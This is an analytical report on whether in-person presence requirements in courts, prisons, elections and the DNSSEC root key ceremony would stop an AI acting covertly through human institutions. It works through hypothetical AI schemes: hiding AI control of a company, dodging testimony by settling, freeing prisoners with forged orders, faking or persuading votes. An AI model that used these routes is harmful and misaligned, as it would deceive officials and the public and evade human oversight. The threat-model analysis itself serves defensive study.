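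Suppose a factory requires 20 meetings with officials before it opens. If each has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that none does is about 82%. At 5% each, it falls to 36%. The chance of exposure at each meeting depends far more on what the factory makes than on who represents it. An AI that wanted a data centre could describe the building accurately at every meeting and leave out only who was giving the orders, which none of the forms require. An AI that wanted missiles would have to get an explosives licence in the names of real people, or hide the explosives from every inspector who visited.

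## Appearing in court

A company that rents buildings and employs people will sooner or later be sued, and it may be prosecuted if it breaks the law. Whether an AI running such a company would need a human in the courtroom depends on the role to be filled, because American federal courts have separate rules for criminal defendants, witnesses, parties to civil suits and lawyers. A company can satisfy most of these rules by hiring a lawyer, but it must still supply witnesses.

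### Defendants and witnesses in criminal trials

Rule 43 of the federal criminal rules (reproduced in Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 43*) requires defendants to be present for the plea, every stage of the trial and the sentencing. This is the strictest form of named-person presence, because nobody can stand in for the defendant, and in felony cases the defendant can't even choose to plead guilty by video. *To Be Physically Present or Not to be Physically Present* (2019) discusses *United States v. Bethea*, in which an appeals court held in 2018 that a man who had asked for a video hearing could not waive his physical presence. Prison Legal News describes a resentencing case in which another appeals court held that the right to be present means being physically present.

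In federal misdemeanour cases, which carry at most a year in prison, a judge can hold the whole case by video, or without the defendant, if the defendant agrees in writing. In Washington, D.C.'s local courts, judges may also take felony pleas and pass sentence by video, under *Sup. Ct. R. D.C. 43*.

Under Rule 43, an organisation charged with a crime doesn't have to send anyone to court except its lawyer. A company run by an AI could therefore go through a felony trial without a director or employee in the room, and the court could fine it but not jail it. However, prosecutors can also charge the people behind a company, and a human director facing charges would have to attend.

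The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront prosecution witnesses, so they must normally testify in the same room as the defendant. The Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception in *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), a child-abuse case. The child testified in a separate room with the prosecutor and defence lawyer, while the judge, jury and defendant watched on one-way closed-circuit television.

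The Court set two conditions. Keeping the witness and the defendant apart must be necessary to serve an important public policy, and there must be other assurances that the testimony is reliable. In Craig's case the assurances were the oath, cross-examination and the jury's view of the child's manner. The judge must also find, from evidence about that particular child, that facing the defendant would traumatize the child enough to impair their ability to communicate.

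After *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), in which the Court took a stricter view of the right to confrontation, lawyers spent two decades wondering whether *Craig* was still good law. It seems to be. In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (November 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Craig* test and reversed a Mississippi decision that had upheld the use of a screen between a child and the defendant. It held that a judge can't simply rely on a state statute authorising screens but has to hear evidence and make a finding about the individual child. A blog post on the case argues that the two older decisions are compatible because *Crawford* requires witnesses to testify at trial, under oath and subject to cross-examination, while *Craig* governs how a small group of them may do so.

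Courts have been less willing to let adults testify by video merely because they are far away. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to adopt a rule that would have let unavailable witnesses testify by two-way video in federal criminal trials, according to *The Perils of Virtual Trials* (2020), an article from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Four years later, in *United States v. Yates*, an appeals court threw out convictions because two witnesses had testified by video from Australia. They had been unwilling to travel, and the court held that the prosecutors' wish to resolve the case efficiently didn't make video necessary. So an AI trying to get someone convicted on false testimony would need a human willing to lie under oath, in person, in front of the accused.

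### Witnesses in civil cases

A party to a civil suit usually doesn't have to come to court, because a lawyer can conduct the whole case. But a judge can require someone with authority to settle to be present or reachable, and either side can call the other as a witness.

Witnesses at a civil trial have to testify in open court. Rule 43(a) of the civil rules allows live video only for good cause, in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Judges read this narrowly, because an official note from 1996 gives a sudden emergency as the typical reason. A litigant who has known from the start that a witness lives abroad may therefore have a harder time getting permission for video than one whose witness breaks a leg the week before trial.

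Federal rule-makers are considering whether to delete the words "in compelling circumstances" and keep the rest. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee, contains the working draft. Under the draft, a witness's inconvenience alone would not justify video testimony, and a judge could refuse it even if both sides agreed. The committee mainly argues that when a witness can't come, the realistic alternative to video is a deposition, which is testimony taken before trial. Depositions become outdated, lawyers fight over which parts to play, and jurors struggle to stay awake for them.

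Vance acknowledges a weakness in the case for the change. Committee staff searched for decisions in which a judge wanted to allow remote testimony but felt the rule prevented it, and found none, though judges may not write such things down. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judicial Proposal to Ease Remote Testimony Limits Draws Concerns* (2026), one chief judge at a January 2026 meeting worried about being "besieged" with requests. Lawyers for Civil Justice (2026), which represents the defence side, argues that depositions already solve the problem of absent witnesses and that no new facts justify a radical revision. The committee hadn't put the change out for public comment by May.

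A related amendment is much further along. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *In re Kirkland* that a subpoena can't force a distant witness to testify by video, even if the judge has approved video testimony. In April 2026 the committee voted unanimously for a new Rule 45(c) that would undo this ruling. The new rule could take effect in December 2027, and would let a court compel a company's human officer to testify by video from across the country.

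England and Wales give judges far more freedom. Since 2022, criminal courts there have been able to direct anyone taking part, including the defendant, to attend by live video or audio if that serves the interests of justice. Jurors may attend by video, but only if they are all in the same place. In civil cases, a judge may let a witness give evidence by video without finding compelling circumstances.

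### What stayed on video after the pandemic

Courts moved online quickly in 2020. The Pew Charitable Trusts counted about 1.1 million remote hearings in Texas between March 2020 and February 2021. It also found that Michigan's courts held more than 35,000 video hearings in April and May 2020, up from none in the same months of 2019. Jury trials went online too. Coreen Wilson, now a Washington state judge, worked as a lawyer on the first binding civil jury trial by video in the United States, according to Law360's *Approach The Bench*.

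In the CARES Act of March 2020, Congress allowed federal courts to hold felony pleas and sentencings by video as an emergency measure. The defendant had to consent, the district's chief judge had to find that meeting in person would seriously endanger public health, and the trial judge had to explain why delay would seriously harm the interests of justice. An appeals court decision on FindLaw held that consent alone wasn't enough. The authority lapsed in May 2023, and these hearings returned to the courtroom. Some lawyers still ask for exceptions. In *United States v. Taparan* (2025), a judge of the District Court of the Virgin Islands observed that a lawyer who wanted a remote plea hearing had cited no authority for one.

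The federal courts kept some remote access for the public. JD Supra's *Is the Future of the Civil Trial Hybrid?* describes a September 2023 policy that expanded live audio from civil and bankruptcy proceedings. But the federal judiciary opposed two bills to allow cameras in courtrooms, citing deepfakes, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

The Justice Department's immigration courts may hold deportation hearings by video, but some judges now prefer people to attend in person. Hay and Thompson (2026) reported in *Judges’ Crackdown On Virtual Hearings in Honolulu Adds Hurdles For Immigrants* that new judges in Honolulu require immigrants and their lawyers to attend in person at least four times as often as before. Immigrants who live on other islands have to pay for their own flights and sometimes their lawyer's. Judges almost automatically order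 the deportation of anyone who doesn't turn up.

The best-known studies of whether video changes outcomes predate the pandemic, and they suggest that it can hurt the person on the screen. A 2010 article by Shari Diamond and colleagues examined bail hearings in Cook County, Illinois, which moved most felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television in 1999. Average bail in those cases then rose by about half, while it didn't change for offences, such as homicide, whose hearings stayed in person, so it's unlikely that judges had simply become harsher in general. A modern video call might do less damage than the equipment of 1999, though.

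Ingrid Eagly, a law professor, found a different mechanism in a 2015 study of detained immigrants. Those who appeared by video were more likely to be ordered deported than those who appeared in person, but judges didn't reject their claims at a higher rate. They were less likely to find a lawyer or apply to stay. If Eagly is right, appearing by video mainly discouraged people from fighting their cases, and it presumably wouldn't discourage an AI litigant.

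### The Dewald avatar

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald tried to have a computer-generated man argue for him before a New York appeals court. Dewald was representing himself in an employment dispute and had permission to play a video. *US man uses AI-avatar to plead case in court* (Robbie, 2025) describes how the figure in the video began to address the five judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels interrupted to ask whether the figure was a lawyer in the case. Dewald replied that he had generated it and that it wasn't a real person.

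A New York justice had the video switched off when Dewald, a litigant, used an AI avatar to present his oral argument. *New York Court Rejects Litigant's AI Avatar During Oral Argument* (2025) quotes her as telling him, "I don't appreciate being misled." His application hadn't mentioned an avatar. Dewald later apologised and explained that he had expected the avatar to deliver the argument without his mumbling and stumbling.

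The judges had already agreed to hear a recording, and Dewald was sitting in the room, so the rebuke was mostly about disclosure. The avatar was easy to detect because it looked nothing like Dewald, and he answered the judge's question honestly. If he had attended only by video, as a convincing copy of himself, the judges would have found it much harder to notice. But courts have help that a bank checking a stranger's selfie lacks, because the opposing party often knows the litigant and would want to expose a fake.

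An AI could also speak through a human. In January 2023 DoNotPay, a startup that sold automated legal help, planned to have a defendant in a traffic case repeat whatever its software dictated through an earpiece. Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, called off the plan and said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

### Who may speak for a company

People may represent themselves in federal court, but companies must use a lawyer. The case usually cited for this is *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), in which an association of prisoners asked to sue without paying court fees. The Supreme Court refused because only human beings can qualify as poor under the fee statute. It also noted in passing that for most of two centuries corporations had been able to appear in federal court only through licensed counsel. Lower courts apply this rule to LLCs, including those with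 a single owner. An AI that acts through a company would therefore have to hire a lawyer to defend the company's property.

Hiring a lawyer needn't involve a meeting, since lawyers take on clients by email and file documents electronically. But a careful lawyer will want to know who is giving the instructions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer for an organisation deals with its authorised officers, employees and shareholders. An AI is none of these, so a human director would have to confirm what the company wants. The lawyer also can't knowingly help a client commit a crime or fraud, and may reveal confidences to prevent a death or serious injury. Many small-claims courts let an employee speak for a company instead of a lawyer, and in England an authorised employee can do this even at a full trial if the judge allows it.

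The lawyer can't testify for the company, and testimony is where a secret AI would face the greatest risk of exposure. Rule 30(b)(6) of the civil rules lets the other side choose subjects and make the company name a human to answer questions about them under oath. The company has to prepare that person with whatever it knows. If the subject is how the company decided to dismiss a worker or cancel a contract, an honest witness would have to say that an AI decided. A witness who lied would commit perjury, and one who knew nothing would lead to more questions and possibly a penalty from the judge.

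The questioning may take place by video, so physical presence matters little here. The obstacle is that a human must answer for the company to an opponent with money at stake. A zoning official who is told the director is away may drop the matter, but an unpaid supplier's lawyer won't. Andon Labs could answer questions about its shop without embarrassment, since it publicises the AI's role. A company that hid its AI could usually avoid such questions by paying to settle early or by requiring private arbitration in its contracts. If it ignored the suit, the court would enter judgment against it and the winner could seize its assets.

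### Warrants by telephone

The rules are much looser for orders that courts issue. Federal judges have been able to issue search warrants by telephone since 1977, and a 2011 rule covers other reliable electronic means. The officer sends or reads the application to the judge, who puts the officer under oath remotely, asks questions and keeps a record. The judge then signs the warrant and sends it, or tells the officer to sign the judge's name on a copy.

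Only a federal officer or government lawyer can apply for a federal warrant, so an AI cannot lawfully do so. But a police officer may have written the judge's name on the document brought to the suspect's door, so the signature proves very little by itself. The householder relies on the uniformed officers who brought it.

No officers accompany an order or request sent by email. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests. Such requests don't need a judge's signature, and companies answer them quickly because someone's life may be in danger.

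### Prisoners freed on forged orders

In the autumn of 2013, a Florida prison released Joseph Jenkins and Charles Walker, who were serving life sentences for murder, eleven days apart. Forged court papers had cut both sentences to 15 years. The papers went through the Orange County clerk's office, which had no way to authenticate the thousands of pages it handled each day. A spokeswoman described the office as "kind of like the post office," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida hunts for convicted killers who used forged papers to escape prison*.

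Both men then went to the county jail to register as felons, as Florida law required. Staff took their fingerprints and photographs, checked their records and let them leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *National manhunt for Florida 'escapees' freed by paperwork*. The requirement to appear in person and the biometric checks correctly identified the men, but the orders that had freed them were false.

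Police caught the pair at a motel on 19 October. The local news site FlaglerLive reported that investigators knew of at least five other attempts with forged papers, going back to 2009, one of them by Jenkins. Officers arrested four people over the scheme that December.

The forgers had used the name of Belvin Perry, the circuit's chief judge, whose signature anyone could find online because he had presided over the televised murder trial of Casey Anthony in 2011. Within days Perry ordered clerks to confirm every change of sentence with the judge or the judge's assistant before passing it on. He also barred clerks from accepting judges' orders from drop-off boxes and required assistants to log each change, according to Fox News (2015). The state's Corrections Department also began asking the judge named in an order to confirm it. New York's prisons already accepted only originals and verified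 the seal and signatures, a spokeswoman said in Criminal Legal News' *PLN quoted in article re Florida escapes due to forged court documents* (2013).

Other prisons have made the same mistake before and since:

| Place and year | What the prison or jail acted on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2014 | An email that appeared to come from a court | A man awaiting trial for fraud walked out, and a judge jailed him for the escape in 2015 |
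| Alabama, 2016 | A fake judicial order | The inmate left jail early, in November |
| Alberta, 2025 | Apparently a fake order halting the prosecution | The woman posted about her life on the run on social media |
| Arizona, 2025 | Papers with a copied court seal | Officials noticed about two months later |

The London case is the closest to what an AI could do, because Neil Moore did everything from his cell with a smuggled phone. Gander (2015) notes in *Neil Moore* that staff released him even though Moore's email got the name of the court wrong. In Arizona, the court had already refused to cancel David Cramer's sentences when the prison let him go. His family maintains that the papers that led to his release are real (ABC15, *They're signed and sealed*), but the court system says the judge never signed them.

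Honest mistakes are probably far more common than forgeries. Prisons in England and Wales released 179 people in error in the year to March 2026, according to Q Radio's *179 prisoners freed in error in England and Wales in single year*. The Ministry of Justice says the causes include misplaced warrants and miscalculated sentences. Since December 2025 prisons have been able to take queries about warrants to a special unit, which dealt with more than 1,000 matters in its first months, according to a minister's letter published by the UK Parliament. The government will also check fingerprints and faces at release, according to its *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*. Those checks should stop prisons from freeing the wrong person, but they can't detect a false release order, as the Florida jail discovered.

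The same American legal system can therefore bar a willing defendant from pleading guilty by video, yet free murderers from prison because of a forged letter. The strict rules protect the fairness of what happens in front of the judge, who is there and paying attention. Outside the courtroom, clerks and guards carry out the orders, and they handle thousands of real ones and almost never see a fake.

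An AI that can only send messages could exploit this gap, but a forged order works only until somebody asks the court about it. Jenkins was free for 22 days, and the man who used forged papers in 2009 was free for about 16 hours. That might be long enough for a freed prisoner to disappear, or for someone to get data that nobody can take back. Perry's remedy required nobody to travel. Before acting on an order, a clerk only has to call the judge's office, using a number the clerk already had rather than one copied from the order.

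## Voting: Estonia's internet ballot and the American polling place

A clerk who doubts a court order can phone the judge, but officials can't confirm a secret ballot with the voter. The ballot must be separated from the voter's identity before it is counted, so they have to check that identity first. Most countries do this by having people come to a polling place. Estonia also lets people vote online from home, and nearly half of its voters do.

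### How Estonians vote online

Online voting opens on the Monday of election week and closes on Saturday evening, the day before polling day. *Introduction to i-voting*, by Estonia's State Electoral Office, describes the steps:

1. The voter downloads an application and logs in with an identity card and card reader, or with a phone credential called Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. All of them need PIN codes.
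2. The application checks that the person may vote and shows the candidates.
3. The voter chooses, and the application encrypts the choice with a public key. Only a second key can open it, and members of the National Electoral Committee share access to that one.
4. The voter adds a digital signature, and the application sends the vote to a server. A separate service records the time, so that auditors can later tell whether any vote went missing.
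5. The voter can use an app on another device to check that the vote arrived as intended.

This resembles a postal vote in two envelopes, with the choice sealed in the inner one and the signature on the outer one.

People who vote online at home can be coerced by a husband or employer whom a polling booth would keep out. Estonia deals with this by letting people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper vote cancels any online vote. Since 2021 people have been able to cancel an online vote on polling day itself, whereas before they could do so only during the advance voting period. Someone who keeps the victim's ID card and PINs can also vote again online, so the victim's last protection is to go to the polling place with a passport and vote in person. In 2005 Estonia's Supreme Court rejected the objection that re-voting favours online voters, because each of them still has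 only one vote counted.

According to *Online voting*, by the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News, officials can't count the online votes until polling places send their lists of who voted on paper. Officials then cancel repeat votes, separate the signatures from the encrypted votes and mix those votes so that nobody can match one to a person. Usually the next day, auditors check that the mixed votes give the same result as the originals.

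Online voting in Estonia depends on an earlier meeting with an official. The police issue the identity card and take applicants' fingerprints in person, and people generally use the card to set up a phone credential. A card lasts five years, so one trip can cover several elections. E-residents have a similar card but cannot vote.

In Estonia's October 2025 local elections, 270,818 of 594,117 voters (45.6%) voted online, according to *Local elections 2025* (2025) on the official election website, Valimised.ee. FES, a German political foundation, puts the share at 45.8%, using a slightly smaller total, and at 46.9% in the 2021 local elections. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of voters voted online.

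### Criticisms of the Estonian system, and the replies

Before the launch, Estonia's own analysts accepted that the system's weak point was that it had to trust the central servers and voters' computers, but they thought the compromise reasonable. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, disagreed. His team observed the 2013 local elections, found careless security procedures, and showed in a laboratory copy of the system that malicious software could change votes on a voter's computer or on the server. Officials replied that the design already took such attacks into account. The current system, introduced in 2017, makes the count easier to audit.

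In *I-voting* (2025), Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) defends the system by noting that it detected no attacks on election systems during the 2024 European election and that nearly 10% of online voters checked their vote. The lack of detected attacks is weak evidence, since a good attacker would try to avoid detection. The vote checks are more useful evidence. If malware altered 100 votes at random and one voter in ten checked on a clean device, the chance that nobody would see a wrong vote is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%.

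But seeing a wrong vote may not be enough. *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), by twenty-one computer scientists on Princeton's CITP Blog, argues that a voter who detects fraud can't prove it, and that officials can't cancel an election on a few people's word. This objection is strongest when the fraud is small, because ten complaints among 270,000 online votes would look like user error, while a thousand would be very hard to explain away.

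The Estonian system also depends on an honest state. In a comment under the scientists' statement, one of the signers wrote that Estonians have to trust the election authorities and whoever issues the cards, but credited Estonia with long experience of Russian cyberattacks. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian cards that could in principle have let an attacker work out a card's secret key. The government held the October elections online anyway, and in November it suspended the affected cards' certificates until their owners updated them. Nobody has shown that anyone exploited the flaw, but an in-person check at enrolment would not have stopped an attacker who did.

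Outside observers have recently been more favourable. The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) described the October 2025 elections, including the online voting, as well organised and transparent. Observers on a short visit can establish that officials followed their procedures, but they can't rule out malware on voters' computers.

### The American mixture

The United States has no national identity card, and its states and counties run elections. In 2024 about three in ten voters voted by post and the rest went to a polling place, on election day or earlier. There a poll worker asks for the voter's name, and in about three dozen states for identification, then marks the name off a list. People normally register only once and can often do it online with a driving licence number, but getting the licence again relies on an earlier visit to an office.

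About thirty states let some voters, mainly soldiers and citizens abroad, return a marked ballot by fax, email or website. Security researchers have opposed this for decades. Verified Voting (2024), a group that campaigns for auditable elections, cites a 2018 report in which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that nobody should return ballots over the internet at present. In 2026 Coles told Maryland legislators that the risks to secrecy, accuracy and public confidence outweigh any benefits.

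CITP Blog gives the fullest version of the argument. Malware on the voter's phone, on the server or on the county's computers can change votes, and one attacker anywhere in the world could alter a very large number at once. In systems that let voters check their ballots, a check that amounts to a receipt lets an attacker buy votes automatically over the internet, while one that doesn't is so confusing that few people use it.

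The statement targeted VoteSecure, voting software that the Mobile Voting Foundation commissioned and released in November 2025. Bradley Tusk, who funds the effort, argues that voting by phone would raise turnout, especially in primaries where few people vote. VoteSecure's developers replied that they and their critics disagreed less about values than about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. The scientists took that as an admission that the flaws are real. The developers' description could also apply to postal voting, which is also unsupervised, but a thief has to steal postal ballots in batches.

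Alabama, at the other extreme, requires an absentee voter to sign an affidavit before a notary or two adult witnesses. Notaries there may notarize a house deed by video, but not this affidavit. The voter can avoid the video ban by signing before two neighbours, which is the weakest kind of presence requirement. A 2024 law probably hinders a remote organiser more than the ban does, because it makes it a crime to pay someone to collect other people's absentee ballot applications. A federal judge limited the law that year to protect voters who need help because they are disabled or can't read.

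### Citizenship papers

Under federal law, people who register to vote must swear that they are citizens and can be prosecuted for lying, but they generally don't have to prove it. The SAVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in April 2025, would require documents such as a passport or birth certificate. By default, people would have to show these in person, according to QuorumCivic's bill summary, *New citizenship proof requirement for voter registration*. People without the documents could make a sworn statement and offer other evidence for an official to assess.

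A later version, the SAVE America Act, has stalled. In July, Reed (2026) reported in *Trump's SAVE America Act faces steep odds in Congress* that it was unlikely to pass. The Senate still hadn't passed it when President Trump blamed that failure for the Republicans' midterm defeat, as Stella (2026) reported in *Trump: Not passing SAVE America Act 'devastating' for GOP in midterms*. The courts may also block it. In *Could a new court ruling undermine Trump's favorite voter suppression bill?*, Saksa (2026) asks how a federal requirement for proof of citizenship could survive if a federal ban on voting by noncitizens could not.

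The government has been checking citizenship remotely. In September 2026 the Supreme Court let it use an expanded database, also called SAVE, to look for noncitizens on voter rolls. Federal law limited how the administration could use the database before the midterms, according to Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect the 2026 election* (2026).

Critics of the bills mostly object to their effect on citizens. *New SAVE Act Bills Would Still Block Millions of Americans from Voting* (Bacskai, 2026) was written for the Brennan Center, which campaigns against such laws, but there is also evidence from Kansas, which tried a milder one. The Kansas rule accepted copies of documents, yet it kept about 31,000 people from registering before courts struck it down. The trial judge found evidence of at most 39 noncitizens who had registered or tried to over nearly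 two decades. A rule that also requires a trip would presumably stop more citizens and more noncitizens, and nearly all the people it stopped would be citizens.

### What 10,000 false votes would take

Suppose somebody wants to add 10,000 false votes in one American state.

At polling places, a person must appear under a registered voter's name to cast each vote. If one impostor could visit ten polling places in a day, casting 10,000 votes would take 1,000 impostors. Under the friction model from the start of this report, even a 0.1% chance of exposure per appearance leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance that all 10,000 go unnoticed. Real voters could also expose the scheme. If only 5% of the people whose names were used turned up later, 500 of them would learn that somebody had already voted in their place.

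Justin Levitt, a law professor, searched for credible cases of impersonation at American polling places and found 31 between 2000 and 2014, when voters cast more than a billion ballots. Some impersonation must have gone unnoticed, but a large fraud would have left hundreds of angry voters finding that someone had already voted in their names. The Associated Press counted all kinds of fraud in six closely fought states in 2020 and found fewer than 475 possible cases among 25.5 million votes, or about 0.002%.

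Postal fraud takes fewer people. In 2018 Mark Harris, a Republican, led by 905 votes in a North Carolina race for Congress. His campaign had hired an operative, Leslie McCrae Dowless, whose workers collected absentee ballots from voters, which state law forbids. Workers testified that they had filled in some votes and signed as witnesses without seeing the voter sign. Harris had won 61% of the postal vote in one county where registered Republicans had requested only 19% of the postal ballots. The state refused to certify the result and ordered a new election.

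Investigators tied the operation to roughly a thousand ballot requests, so getting 10,000 votes would take an operation about ten times larger. If each worker handled 100 ballots, the organiser would need 100 workers, all of whom would know something was wrong, and thousands of voters would remember a stranger taking their ballot. North Carolina required witnesses, as Alabama does, but the workers supplied them.

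Changing votes online might not require anyone to be physically present. In 2010 Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack a trial internet voting system before using it. Within 48 hours Halderman's team controlled the server and changed every vote. Officials took nearly two working days to notice, although the team had set the site to play the University of Michigan's fight song.

| | Polling places | Post | Internet |
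|---|---|---|---|
| People needed on the spot | About 1,000 | About 100 | Possibly none |
| Who might notice | Poll workers, and voters whose names are already marked off | The workers, the voters, anyone who studies the returns | Technicians, and voters who check |
| What investigators have afterwards | Lists, witnesses, paper ballots | Envelopes, signatures, paper ballots | Server records, which the attacker may have altered |

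The headcounts are rough assumptions, but the order is unlikely to change. A presence requirement limits fraud mostly by making each extra fraudulent vote take about as much effort as the last. Insiders can still cheat on a larger scale at polling places by tampering with the counting machines, which is why most states keep paper ballots they can recount by hand.

### Persuading the people who do turn up

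Someone can also gain 10,000 votes by persuading 10,000 people to cast them. An AI can do this without a person acting in its place, and the ballots are valid.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

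Tailoring arguments to the person, which many people fear, added less than one point. The number of checkable facts a model included in the conversation mattered more. Models told to give information were the most persuasive, but one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to do this, compared with 78% otherwise.

In a study of 10,417 Americans, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. Newer models did better in experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by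 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement.

AI models also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two studies scored above the AI's average.

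The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A canvasser who reads out an AI's arguments on a doorstep would presumably lose that advantage, so hiring canvassers may be less effective than sending text messages.

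#### How long it lasts

| Study | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 9.4 points of agreement, on average | 36 to 42% of one model's effect left after a month |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | About 13 percentage points more support on college fees | About 5 after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 12.9 points of agreement | 1.9 after five to ten months |

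The rows use different scales, so only the rates of decline can be compared. In the 2026 study, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation in spring therefore does little for an autumn election, and someone trying to swing a vote would want to talk to people in the last few weeks or keep talking to them until the election. No experiment has tested months of regular political conversation.

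#### Whether it works outside a survey

These experiments measured opinions, but voting is an action, which people take alone and often days later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who had talked to an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to what someone will do. Signing a petition during a survey is also much easier than going out to vote.

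Researchers paid the participants in all these studies to talk. To test how hard it is to reach anyone else, Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

From this they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. The comparison favors chatbots because they assumed that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey, but that advertisements work only 1% as well, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave. With the experts' median of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

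Even on the generous assumption, each conversation adds only about 0.05 of a vote after five weeks, so 10,000 votes would take 200,000 conversations. At $3.68 each, they would cost about $740,000. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect outside surveys, it would take 1.4 million conversations and more than $5 million. That is expensive, but rich campaigns spend far more, and persuading voters doesn't require anyone to impersonate a voter or steal a ballot.

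The main limit seems to be finding people to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks on messaging services and other platforms may keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching its targets. An outsider that has to create thousands of accounts would run into those checks, but an assistant that hundreds of millions of people already consult, sometimes about politics, would not. Its maker's choices about what it argues for could therefore matter much more than an outsider's campaign.

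A persuaded voter still passes every check at the polling place. The poll worker confirms that the person is on the list, gives them one ballot and leaves them alone to mark it. The booth also makes votes harder to buy, since the buyer can't normally see how the person voted. Poll workers shouldn't ask where a voter's opinion came from, because officials who could ask might turn people away for their views.

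## Physical keys and vaulted assets

Some very valuable secrets can be used only when several people are in the same locked room. The best-documented case is the key that protects the internet's naming system. Most other things kept in vaults, including shares and gold, now change owners without anyone opening the vault.

### The key at the top of the naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number of the computer it refers to. The original design gave users no way to check the translation, so someone who tampers with it can send people to a false site. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The operator of each level signs to confirm the key of the level below, starting at the root, a short file that lists who runs .com, .de and every other ending. Software that checks the signatures relies above all on the root key.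 ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, publishes one half of this key and keeps the other half secret.

ICANN keeps the secret half in signing devices, physical objects that store the key and sign with it. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by an outside witness to the process, these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Someone who stole the key and could interfere with people's traffic could forge the root and everything below it for those people.

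The root key mostly signs the working keys of Verisign, the American company that maintains the root file. Verisign uses those keys to sign the file whenever it changes. At each meeting, the root key signs three months of Verisign's keys in advance. As with enrolment, a few strict in-person meetings, here about four a year, are enough to support every signed lookup on the internet.

### Two vaults and fifteen people

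The key is in El Segundo, California, and in Culpeper, Virginia, with spare signing devices at each site. ICANN's affiliate PTI runs both. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people to activate a device, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the number who must be available at each site. (IANA is the name for the functions that PTI performs.)

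| Role | Needed | Available | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | At least 2 | One of the two keys to every deposit box |
| Internal witness | 1 | At least 2 | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator |
| Equipment safe controller | 1 | 2 | The combination of the safe that holds the signing devices |
| Credentials safe controller | 1 | 2 | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes |
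| Crypto officer | 3 | 7 | The other key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's smart card |

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and none may work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign. No contract obliges them to come, and staff escort them everywhere in the building. An officer takes home a metal key, but the smart card stays in the vault in a sealed bag. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The protection is therefore almost entirely physical, and knowing the PIN does not help a remote attacker.

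Everyone in these roles proves their identity in person before starting, and PTI repeats background checks at least every five years. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* puts the minimum attendance at an ordinary ceremony at 13, including the outside auditor, the Verisign representative, technical staff, and a second administrator and witness.

### What happens in the room

The participants follow a printed script. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by the Verisign engineer Duane Wessels, describes most of the steps:

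1. The administrator and the internal witness enter the safe room with the two controllers, who open the safes. Staff bring out a signing device and a laptop.
2. Each officer opens a deposit box with the administrator, using both keys, and takes out the smart card.
3. Staff start the laptop from a disc that nobody can alter and connect it to the signing device by cable.
4. Three officers' cards go into the device one after another, which activates it. The officers must stay for as long as it is active.
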